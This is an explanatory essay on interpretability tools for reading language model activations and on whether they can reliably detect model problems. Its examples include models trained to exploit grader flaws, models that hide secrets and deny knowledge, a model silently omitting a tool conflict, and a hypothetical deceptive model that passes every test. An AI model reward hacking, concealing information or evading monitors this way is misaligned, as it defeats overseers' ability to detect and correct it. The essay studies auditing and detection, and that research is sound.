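The tools that Anthropic's investigators used after the 2026 incidents turn activations directly into words, so investigators don't have to train a dictionary and interpret its features first. Anthropic and outside collaborators published three notable methods of this kind between December 2025 and July 2026. Each describes what a model represents at one point in its computation. An attribution graph also shows which earlier features produced that content and how it affects the answer.

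An older, simpler method is the difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from another. Researchers use it to compute persona vectors, which represent character traits such as flattery, and emotion vectors. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) shows that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence what the model writes. Finding these vectors and steering with them takes little compute, but researchers have to choose the trait or emotion beforehand, and the vector doesn't show how the model arrived at that trait or emotion.

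### Asking a second model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation x at layer 1:

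x′ = x + ‖x‖ · v/‖v‖

This makes the added vector as long as the one already there. If x has length 10 and v has length 50, the oracle receives v scaled to a fifth of its length. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without any adjustment.

The training data had about a million examples. In 600,000, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the activation, a task that requires no human labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, and 64,000 were questions about a model's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 hours on one GPU.

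The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one, called Taboo, the model gives hints for a word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues told the model to reveal the word, recorded its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier internal method 52 per cent. However, prompting the model to continue a phrase such as "The secret is", which doesn't involve reading activations, did better than both on that task.

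A third secret allows a comparison with SAE features. The models had learned whether the user was male or female, and denied knowing. The best earlier internal method for this task used SAE features, and the oracle beat it. The oracle was also much easier to use, since the earlier methods relied on hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps and the oracle needed one question. (The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the better one, which they chose on separate prompts.)

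An oracle could achieve these scores without reading the studied model's thoughts, by reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and then reasoning about that text. To test for this, the team fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. With open models, the oracle answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, up from about 5 per cent without training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35 per cent, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference there. The oracle can evidently extract a little of this knowledge from the activations.

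*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less favourable results from tests of the public oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but false answers when testers pushed for detail. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes retrained versions that are much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

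*Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the subtler risk that an oracle will make inferences that the studied model didn't. The model may represent several clues to a user's nationality without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to guess nationalities could infer this from the clues and wrongly attribute the conclusion to the model. An SAE is less likely to do this, because its encoder only measures activations along set directions and applies a cut-off. A dictionary can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about.

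An oracle's answer gives researchers much less to test than a circuit does, because it is only a sentence and doesn't show how the model produced the content or used it.

### Translating an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation in text without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation x and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², as in an SAE, but with the explanation in place of the list of features.

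The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the error were 0.3 and the distance from the mean were 1, the score would be 0.7.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer being read. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text and fine-tuned both models on the summaries. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor learned to use them better. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

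This objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable or true, so the two models could, for example, develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

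False claims are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean royal history, the verbalizer named a historical chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training doesn't strongly discourage this, presumably because the wrong chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the subject is Korean history. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

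Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They could establish these rules because a reader can check claims about a passage against the passage itself. The claims an auditor cares about describe what the model is thinking, and a reader has no comparable text to check them against.

The team used indirect tests for those claims. In one, it checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without mentioning them, marking a transcript as aware if the explanation for any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were marked as aware, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent) were also marked as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more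 realistic tended to lower the measured awareness. This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but the measure doesn't give the probability that Claude believes it is in a test.

The researchers also tested the explanations by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems to plan the word "rabbit" at the line break of the carrot couplet. In the explanation at that point, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and steered Claude along the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the other endings were odd, which suggests that the edit doesn't give Claude a fully coherent new plan.

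### NLAs beside graphs and features

In one case the team applied an NLA and an attribution graph to the same behaviour. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that number. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

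The attribution graph confirmed the NLA's main suggestion about where the answer came from. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the question. The graph also showed this early result competing with the tool's output. Claude attended to both when it wrote its answer, but the early result had the stronger influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order of work, using NLAs to generate ideas quickly and slower methods to check them.

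The team also compared NLAs with SAE features in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 of them, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in its graders. They trained an NLA and an SAE on the same layer, using only ordinary text that didn't include the invented study.

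Agents with the NLA could find the cause without access to the target's training data. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found explanations that described this as a known bias of the grading models. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the game. It revealed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

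Part of the NLA's advantage came from starting as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the documents. The SAE lacked that knowledge, but in Anthropic's 2025 auditing work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the documents. The NLA's advantage is useful in practice because an auditor could start an NLA from the model being audited. It doesn't show that text describes an activation better than features do.

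The result also depended on the layer. The team used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier feature research had located the concept of a biased grader. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the graders. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the documents, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

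Using NLAs takes far more compute than using a dictionary. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Training the NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. NLAs also can't show which part of an activation led to a particular explanation, how the model combines information across layers, or what procedure it follows. They may miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

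### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation changed slightly, and it needs no second language model. A Jacobian computed on a single prompt reflects both a concept and how the model is using it in that prompt. For example, pushing an activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely in a question about legs, but may promote a superhero's name in a conversation about films. Averaging the Jacobians over many prompts mostly removes these particular effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider".

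The researchers therefore average over a thousand prompts, and over every pair of positions t and t′ in which t′ is the same as t or later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t)

This gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns this into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ)

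Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix it uses to score tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but in earlier layers the logit lens becomes hard to read, while the Jacobian lens still gives sensible words.

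To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appears in the readout at middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude uses it, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

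In 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The exchange resembles the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas question, but it doesn't need a trained dictionary. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than exchanging the answers themselves. The two should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a little of "8".

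The lens can also show steps in order. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49. Separate experiments confirmed that the numbers mattered at those depths. The lens doesn't show how Claude got from 21 to 42, whereas the graph for 36 + 59 proposed a mechanism for that sum.

All of this comes from a small part of the activation, since the directions for the active words account for at most 10 per cent of the variance at each layer. To find out how much that part matters, the researchers computed a direction for each of various concepts by taking the activation for "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into a part made of 16 lens words and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

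The researchers then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the lens part of a different sport's direction brought that sport into Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping in the rest of that direction, at the same strength, did so in 5 per cent. The lens therefore identifies a part of the activation that has unusual influence over what Claude can report.

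### What the lens misses

Much of the model's work doesn't pass through these words. For example, Claude counts characters to decide where to break a line, a task that Gurnee and colleagues studied with features and an attribution graph. Claude breaks the lines in about the right places while the lens shows no numbers, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties doesn't move the break. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

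Line-breaking is the clearest case of a mechanism that features and graphs reveal but the lens does not. Someone using only the lens would have seen no sign that Claude was counting. The lens might also fail to show a harmful habit that worked like line-breaking rather than like deliberate reasoning.

A language test gave a similar result. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens, Claude named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This time "Spanish" had appeared in the readout throughout, even though Claude didn't rely on it to continue the text. A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't prove that the current task depends on it.

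The lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and its readouts for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also tried the same kind of swap in 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a preliminary improvement called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in the text equal weight, so very noisy values at some positions distort the average. The new version groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also traces effects backwards through the model in a different way and filters out meaningless words. In the team's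 tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original. It has one matrix per layer, as before, so it can replace the original directly, but it still doesn't describe how one word leads to the next.

### How much recent work uses dictionaries

The team's research relied mainly on dictionaries and transcoders in 2025 and less on them in 2026. The table sorts 14 publications by main method.

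| Main method | March to December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and transcoders, including theory about their features | 7: *Circuit Tracing*; *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*; the study of attention; the toy models of faithfulness and of interference weights; *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*; the note on withheld answers | 3: the notes on similar-looking features and on turn-averaged SAEs; the study of interference weights in a tiny model |
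| Language models that describe activations | 1: Karvonen and colleagues | 1: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Jacobian lenses | 0 | 2: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*; the J++ note from Anthropic |

This count is incomplete. A feed of Anthropic's interpretability publications lists 23 posts from late March 2025 to early July 2026, and the table includes 12 of them plus two later ones. Nine of the eleven missing posts are from 2025. The other two are a tool for visualising attention heads and the study of emotion concepts. The December 2026 note on the team's changed priorities doesn't present a method.

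By this count, the share of publications built on dictionaries fell from seven in eight to three in six. The change in scale is more noticeable. Two of the three dictionary publications from 2026 are short, preliminary notes, and the third studies only a very small model. The table's two long papers from 2026 introduced NLAs and the Jacobian lens and tested them on Claude models as large as Opus.

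Researchers still use dictionaries as a check in this newer work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their NLA explanations with the SAE features active on the same text and generally found strong agreement. They couldn't measure the agreement precisely because the explanations often contained claims too specific to check against the features.

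## The goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

On 24 April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He was urging more researchers to join the field, and he didn't explain how to tell whether the company had met the goal.

In the essay, Amodei also saw a realistic path to interpretability becoming "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", which he called a true "MRI for AI". He would bet strongly on the field getting there within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) on its current trajectory, but he gave no odds for the 2027 goal.

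The goal makes more sense as a step toward the forecast achievement, with a tool that catches most problems in the models of the day even if it can't handle much more advanced ones. If the goal and the forecast described the same achievement, Anthropic would have been aiming to finish more than two years before the earliest date its chief executive was willing to bet on. Amodei didn't draw this distinction himself.

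Anthropic may have based the date more on when it would need the tool than on how long the research should take. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and worried that researchers might not have 5 to 10 years to develop interpretability.

Press coverage could make the goal sound larger than it was. Gülen (2025) reported Amodei's wording fairly closely, but the article's headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, described a more ambitious goal. Detecting a problem takes less understanding than decoding a model, because researchers can detect a problem without knowing what caused it.

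### Which problems, how reliably and by when

Amodei's proposed "brain scan" gives some idea of which problems he had in mind. It would identify tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. These are hard to count in the same units. If a hundred jailbreaks work on a model, they could be counted as a hundred problems or as one. "Most" also doesn't account for severity, since a tool that found nine harmless quirks but missed one tendency towards sabotage would have found 90 per cent of the problems.

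"Reliably" could mean that the tool succeeds on nearly every attempt, that it rarely gives false warnings, or both. Anthropic's investigator agent succeeded in 13 per cent of its attempts at an auditing game. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability can offer high reliability.

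It is also unclear how much interpretability has to do by itself. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, features and the model's own remarks both pointed to its growing recognition of tests. That would count as a success if interpretability only has to contribute to finding a problem, but much less clearly if it has to find the problem without clues from behaviour.

The deadline is also ambiguous. Anthropic gave itself 20 months if "by 2027" means by the start of the year, or 32 months if it means by the end.

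### Measuring a detection rate

To show that a tool finds most of a model's problems, researchers need to know how many there are, and nobody knows this for Claude. Researchers can instead test the tool on problems they planted, because they know the total. Amodei's essay mentions an auditing game in which several teams found a planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the game had only one planted problem, so the result can't show what share of problems the tools would find.

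Suppose that researchers plant 20 different problems and a tool finds 14, or 70 per cent. With so few problems, luck could have moved the result a long way from the tool's true rate. A standard way to express this is the 95 per cent Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.7, n is 20, and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the result is compatible with a true detection rate slightly below half, which would not be "most". If the tool found 140 out of 200 problems, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 76 per cent.

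Under a stricter standard, where "reliably" meant a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, finding all 20 problems would not be enough, because the interval would still start at 84 per cent. The tool would have to find 35 out of 35. Anthropic's conversational auditing agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in 2025, which gives an interval of 40 to 89 per cent. These calculations also assume that the problems are independent. If researchers planted five kinds of problem in four models each, the 20 results might provide little more evidence than five would.

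A tool could also find every planted problem by raising an alarm about everything, so a test has to include cases with nothing wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 behaviours, of which 10 are real problems. The tool detects 90 per cent of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless behaviours. It will find 9 of the 10 problems and raise about 50 false alarms on the 990 harmless behaviours, so only about 15 per cent of its warnings will be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent.

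The auditor could run a second test on everything the first one flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 8 real problems and 2 or 3 false alarms would remain. That list would be manageable, though it would leave out one more real problem. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes.

False alarms are a particular problem for the plan to check every feature. With a dictionary of 30 million features, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and researchers might have to investigate each one.

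### From planted problems to natural ones

Even a large and careful test on planted problems might overstate how well a tool works on natural ones. Researchers can plant only problems they have thought of, and the auditors usually know there is something to find. A bad behaviour planted by training on many examples of it may also leave a stronger trace than one that emerges gradually from a mixture of ordinary training data. The results of AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted each behaviour, which suggests that such differences matter.

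Suppose half of a model's natural problems resemble the planted ones, and the tool finds 70 per cent of that half. If the other half are subtler and the tool finds 20 per cent of them, it finds 45 per cent overall. It would miss most of the natural problems even though the planted test was accurate for problems like the planted ones.

Amodei made a similar distinction in 2025, noting that models had lied or deceived in experiments when researchers guided their training "in a somewhat artificial way", but that there was no evidence of dangerous behaviour emerging more naturally. The security incidents of 2026 were natural cases of dangerous behaviour, but they are not clear evidence of the general intent to gain power that also concerned him.

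Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes them as proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI found that models which often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. However, models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. Planted problems might likewise show which auditing tool is better, even if the detection rate doesn't carry over.

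A tool can also become less reliable once developers act on its warnings. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so they can check the model fairly afterwards. He therefore advises against training production models directly on features or circuits, and against consulting the results too often during a training run. If a company kept retraining a model until the tool stopped giving warnings, the problem might be gone, or the model might now represent it in a way that the tool misses. A detection rate measured earlier on planted problems would no longer be a good guide.

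Researchers could roughly estimate the detection rate for natural problems by checking how many of the problems found by another method were also found using features. If conversations and transcripts revealed 10 natural problems, and a separate team working only with features had already flagged 6 of them, the detection rate for problems of that kind would be 60 per cent. The features team would have to record its findings first, because it is easy to find a relevant feature once the behaviour is known. The estimate would leave out problems that don't show up in behaviour, which are the ones interpretability is most needed for.

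None of Anthropic's best-known audits includes a count like this. In those audits, features mostly helped explain behaviour people had already noticed. The company's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the 2026 security incidents. Interpretability can help with some problems, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it reliably detects most of them.

### Anthropic's later statements

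Since April 2025, Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated the goal, redefined it, reported progress against it or formally dropped it. There could be a passing mention in Amodei's long essays or in the company's system cards and risk reports. Several of the company's later documents cover the same subject.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, so 2027 was still within the range that worried him. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In 2025 he had been "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down, even within democratic countries. He had hoped instead to speed up interpretability research and to gain a year or two for it through export controls on chips.

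In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". He proposed five principles for legislation, none of which is a standard for interpretability: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of development.

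The sequel also announced steps that Anthropic was taking itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company is checking how significant new algorithms affect safety and monitorability (how easily people can tell what a model is doing and why) before it uses them in training. By avoiding designs that are harder to monitor, Anthropic could make problems easier to detect without improving the tools.

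Anthropic's formal commitments are in separate documents. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing severe risks, took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says this version introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals meant to be "ambitious but achievable". If the 2027 goal had become an official target, it would probably appear in the roadmap.

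The nearest equivalent in the May 2026 roadmap was a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic planned to assess by 1 October whether the model's behaviour followed the constitution. The assessments would include interpretability findings, and the company would check its methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

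This commitment was much more modest than the one in Amodei's essay. Interpretability was one of several sources of evidence, and Anthropic could meet the commitment by carrying out and publishing the assessments. It set no detection rate, so even fully meeting it would not have shown that interpretability finds most problems.

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had also tested its arguments for Claude's alignment on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. Another part of the goal was a regular review of training data, which Anthropic stopped running routinely because it had found nothing that existing checks missed. The company is now reconsidering which alignment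 goals are most effective. The remaining goals on the roadmap cover security, misuse, policy and the monitoring of internal AI development, and none sets a target for interpretability.

In the same update, Anthropic reported on another safety goal, which it could measure with a clear comparison. It wanted to build a system that found weaknesses in its safeguards better than participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. The company tested the system on eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic declared the goal complete ahead of its January 2027 deadline. An equivalent test for interpretability could compare auditors who have access to a model's internals with auditors who don't, on problems neither group knows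 about beforehand.

Anthropic is cautious when it describes its interpretability work more generally. On its research pages, it says its methods make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning", which is a weaker claim than reliable detection.

On 3 December 2026, four weeks before the earlier reading of the deadline, Lindsey wrote that the team was focusing more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from then is June 2028, after even the end of 2027. One of the team's aims is to monitor models for misalignment that the models don't put into words. A tool that did this well would cover some of the most important problems in Amodei's goal, but someone would still have to measure its detection rate before anyone could call it reliable.

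## The arguments for patience and Anthropic's change of priorities

A research programme can fall short because it is a dead end or because the problem needs more time, and it can take years to tell which. In its 2023 strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet" and promised to change direction if other work turned out to be more promising.

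Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for several possibilities. If the problem is easy, existing kinds of training will probably be enough. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence of that and raise the alarm. Success at interpretability seemed the best hope in the cases between these extremes, which the company called "medium-hard scenarios". Someone who thinks those scenarios unlikely has less reason to be patient with the research, however good it is.

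### Models that hide their aims

The main argument for the bet concerns a future model that passes every safety test, including honeypots. The model might be safe, or it might be behaving well only until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is hiding its aims. If a deceptive model would fail the tests half the time, a pass lowers the chance to 2.6 per cent. If it is skilled enough to pass every time, a pass leaves the chance at 5 per cent, and further tests of the same kind don't help. Evidence from inside the model could still change the figure if honest and deceptive models differ internally in ways researchers can detect.

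Amodei compares testing a model for deception through its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody would rely on them. He thinks the opacity of models has also kept the debate about such risks from being resolved. In 2025 researchers had no way to catch a model planning a deception, so people had to judge theoretical arguments. Some found these compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both groups.

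Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that behaviour is unreliable evidence, but thinks proponents of interpretability hold behavioural tests to a standard that their own methods can't meet either. SAEs and transcoders miss things, and researchers have no record of what a model really computes to measure their progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and partly learned patterns alongside the structures that researchers can read. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the readable part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

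Showing that something is absent is especially hard. Evidence of deceptive reasoning may reveal that a model is dishonest, but a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that it is honest. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent. Nanda therefore expects interpretability to be better at demonstrating misalignment than at ruling it out. He also doubts that any current line of research will reach high reliability for superintelligent systems, which he loosely defines as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

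He also thinks behavioural methods can improve a lot. Investigators can read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that it already rules out a test, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Anthropic's investigators used methods like these after the 2026 security incidents and learned more from them than from reading activations.

Nanda concludes that interpretability belongs among several imperfect safeguards. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses 60 per cent. If the misses are independent, 12 per cent of dangerous models get past both. If the tool catches only models that the tests also catch, 20 per cent still get through. Catching 99.9 per cent of dangerous models would take five independent safeguards that each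 miss 20 per cent.

Nanda first aimed his critique at the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then acknowledged that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly go that far. He and Amodei still disagree about whether interpretability can become a reliable tool. Nanda presents his view as an uncertain forecast and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover. His position supports continued investment but weakens the case for waiting, because if interpretability will only ever be a partial tool, researchers should be able to show its value on today's models.

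### Seventeen months of progress

Patience is easier to justify when a field is moving quickly. In the 17 months to March 2025, Anthropic went from building a dictionary for a one-layer model to tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In April 2025, Amodei pointed out that only a year earlier, researchers could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it.

This record shows that the methods can be applied to much larger models, but it is weaker evidence that they can explain most of what such a model does. The working features for Claude 3 Sonnet amounted to about 1 per cent of the concepts Amodei expected in even a small model, and the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. These shares would have to rise, even as models kept growing, to support the kind of audit Amodei wanted.

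Changes in models have also made single attribution graphs less useful. A language model runs once for every token it writes, and an attribution graph explains one of those runs. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. According to Google DeepMind, most mechanistic interpretability implicitly focuses on single runs and doesn't carry over to reasoning models.

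Part of the difficulty is that the model chooses each token partly at random, and each choice becomes part of the input to every later run. If researchers edit one sentence of the reasoning and the answer changes, they can't tell from one attempt whether the edit or chance caused the change. They can let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the sentence probably mattered. This method treats sentences as the steps of a computation, much as a graph treats features, and it needs no dictionary. DeepMind's team thinks such problems are tractable but badly neglected.

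Researchers might keep up with larger models by having AI do the analysis. In 2023, Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would become very important, because AI capabilities seemed to be growing exponentially and interpretability might have to grow with them. But he preferred interpretability that people could do themselves. He compared automated analysis to the proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps that computers have proved in a way no human can follow.

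Using AI to carry out a safety audit raises a further problem, because people would have to trust that AI. Ways around this might make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods, which would remove much of its value in a portfolio like Nanda's. Olah was more comfortable with AI speeding up the research while people verify the important parts.

### Whether understanding has to be broad

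Low returns so far are less discouraging if the benefits of understanding come mainly at the end. Olah gives a reason to expect this. Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance on a set of examples, but "this model will never lie" is a claim about every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the tests. Checking every feature might support such a claim, but only if the list of features is complete.

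Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object that complex systems resist mechanistic explanation. Forecasters don't explain a storm by following individual air molecules, and more patience wouldn't make that a good method. The behaviour of a network with billions of weights may depend on so many small contributions that any accurate account would be nearly as complicated as the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from high-level patterns in a model's activations and work down.

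Olah's 2023 essay contains a partial reply, since he never expected people to understand a large model one feature at a time. Programmers can reduce their work to machine instructions and mathematicians can reduce theirs to axioms, but neither usually works at that level. They can use the lower level to check claims made at a higher one. Olah also thought it could show where a high-level rule will fail. The ideal gas law works well until a gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception takes a more detailed theory. AI safety researchers particularly need to find such exceptions.

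He expected features to be organised in a way that would make them manageable. In vision models, many features come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and the connections between them follow the same pattern across the family. Someone who understands one member therefore understands much about the rest, just as a person can understand a database with millions of entries because the entries share a structure. Related features also tended to be strongly connected, so researchers might be able to group features by looking only at the weights.

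It would also help if the same features appeared in different models. Olah compares this to cell biology, which would be a much less useful science if every species had entirely different cell parts. If features recur, work on one Claude model makes the next one easier to understand; otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each important model.

Most of Olah's examples came from vision models, and he acknowledged that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models. The evidence since then is mixed. The curve behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting features is the kind of simplification he hoped for. But Turner, Wu and Batson studied a tiny model with millions of useful connections, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument better.

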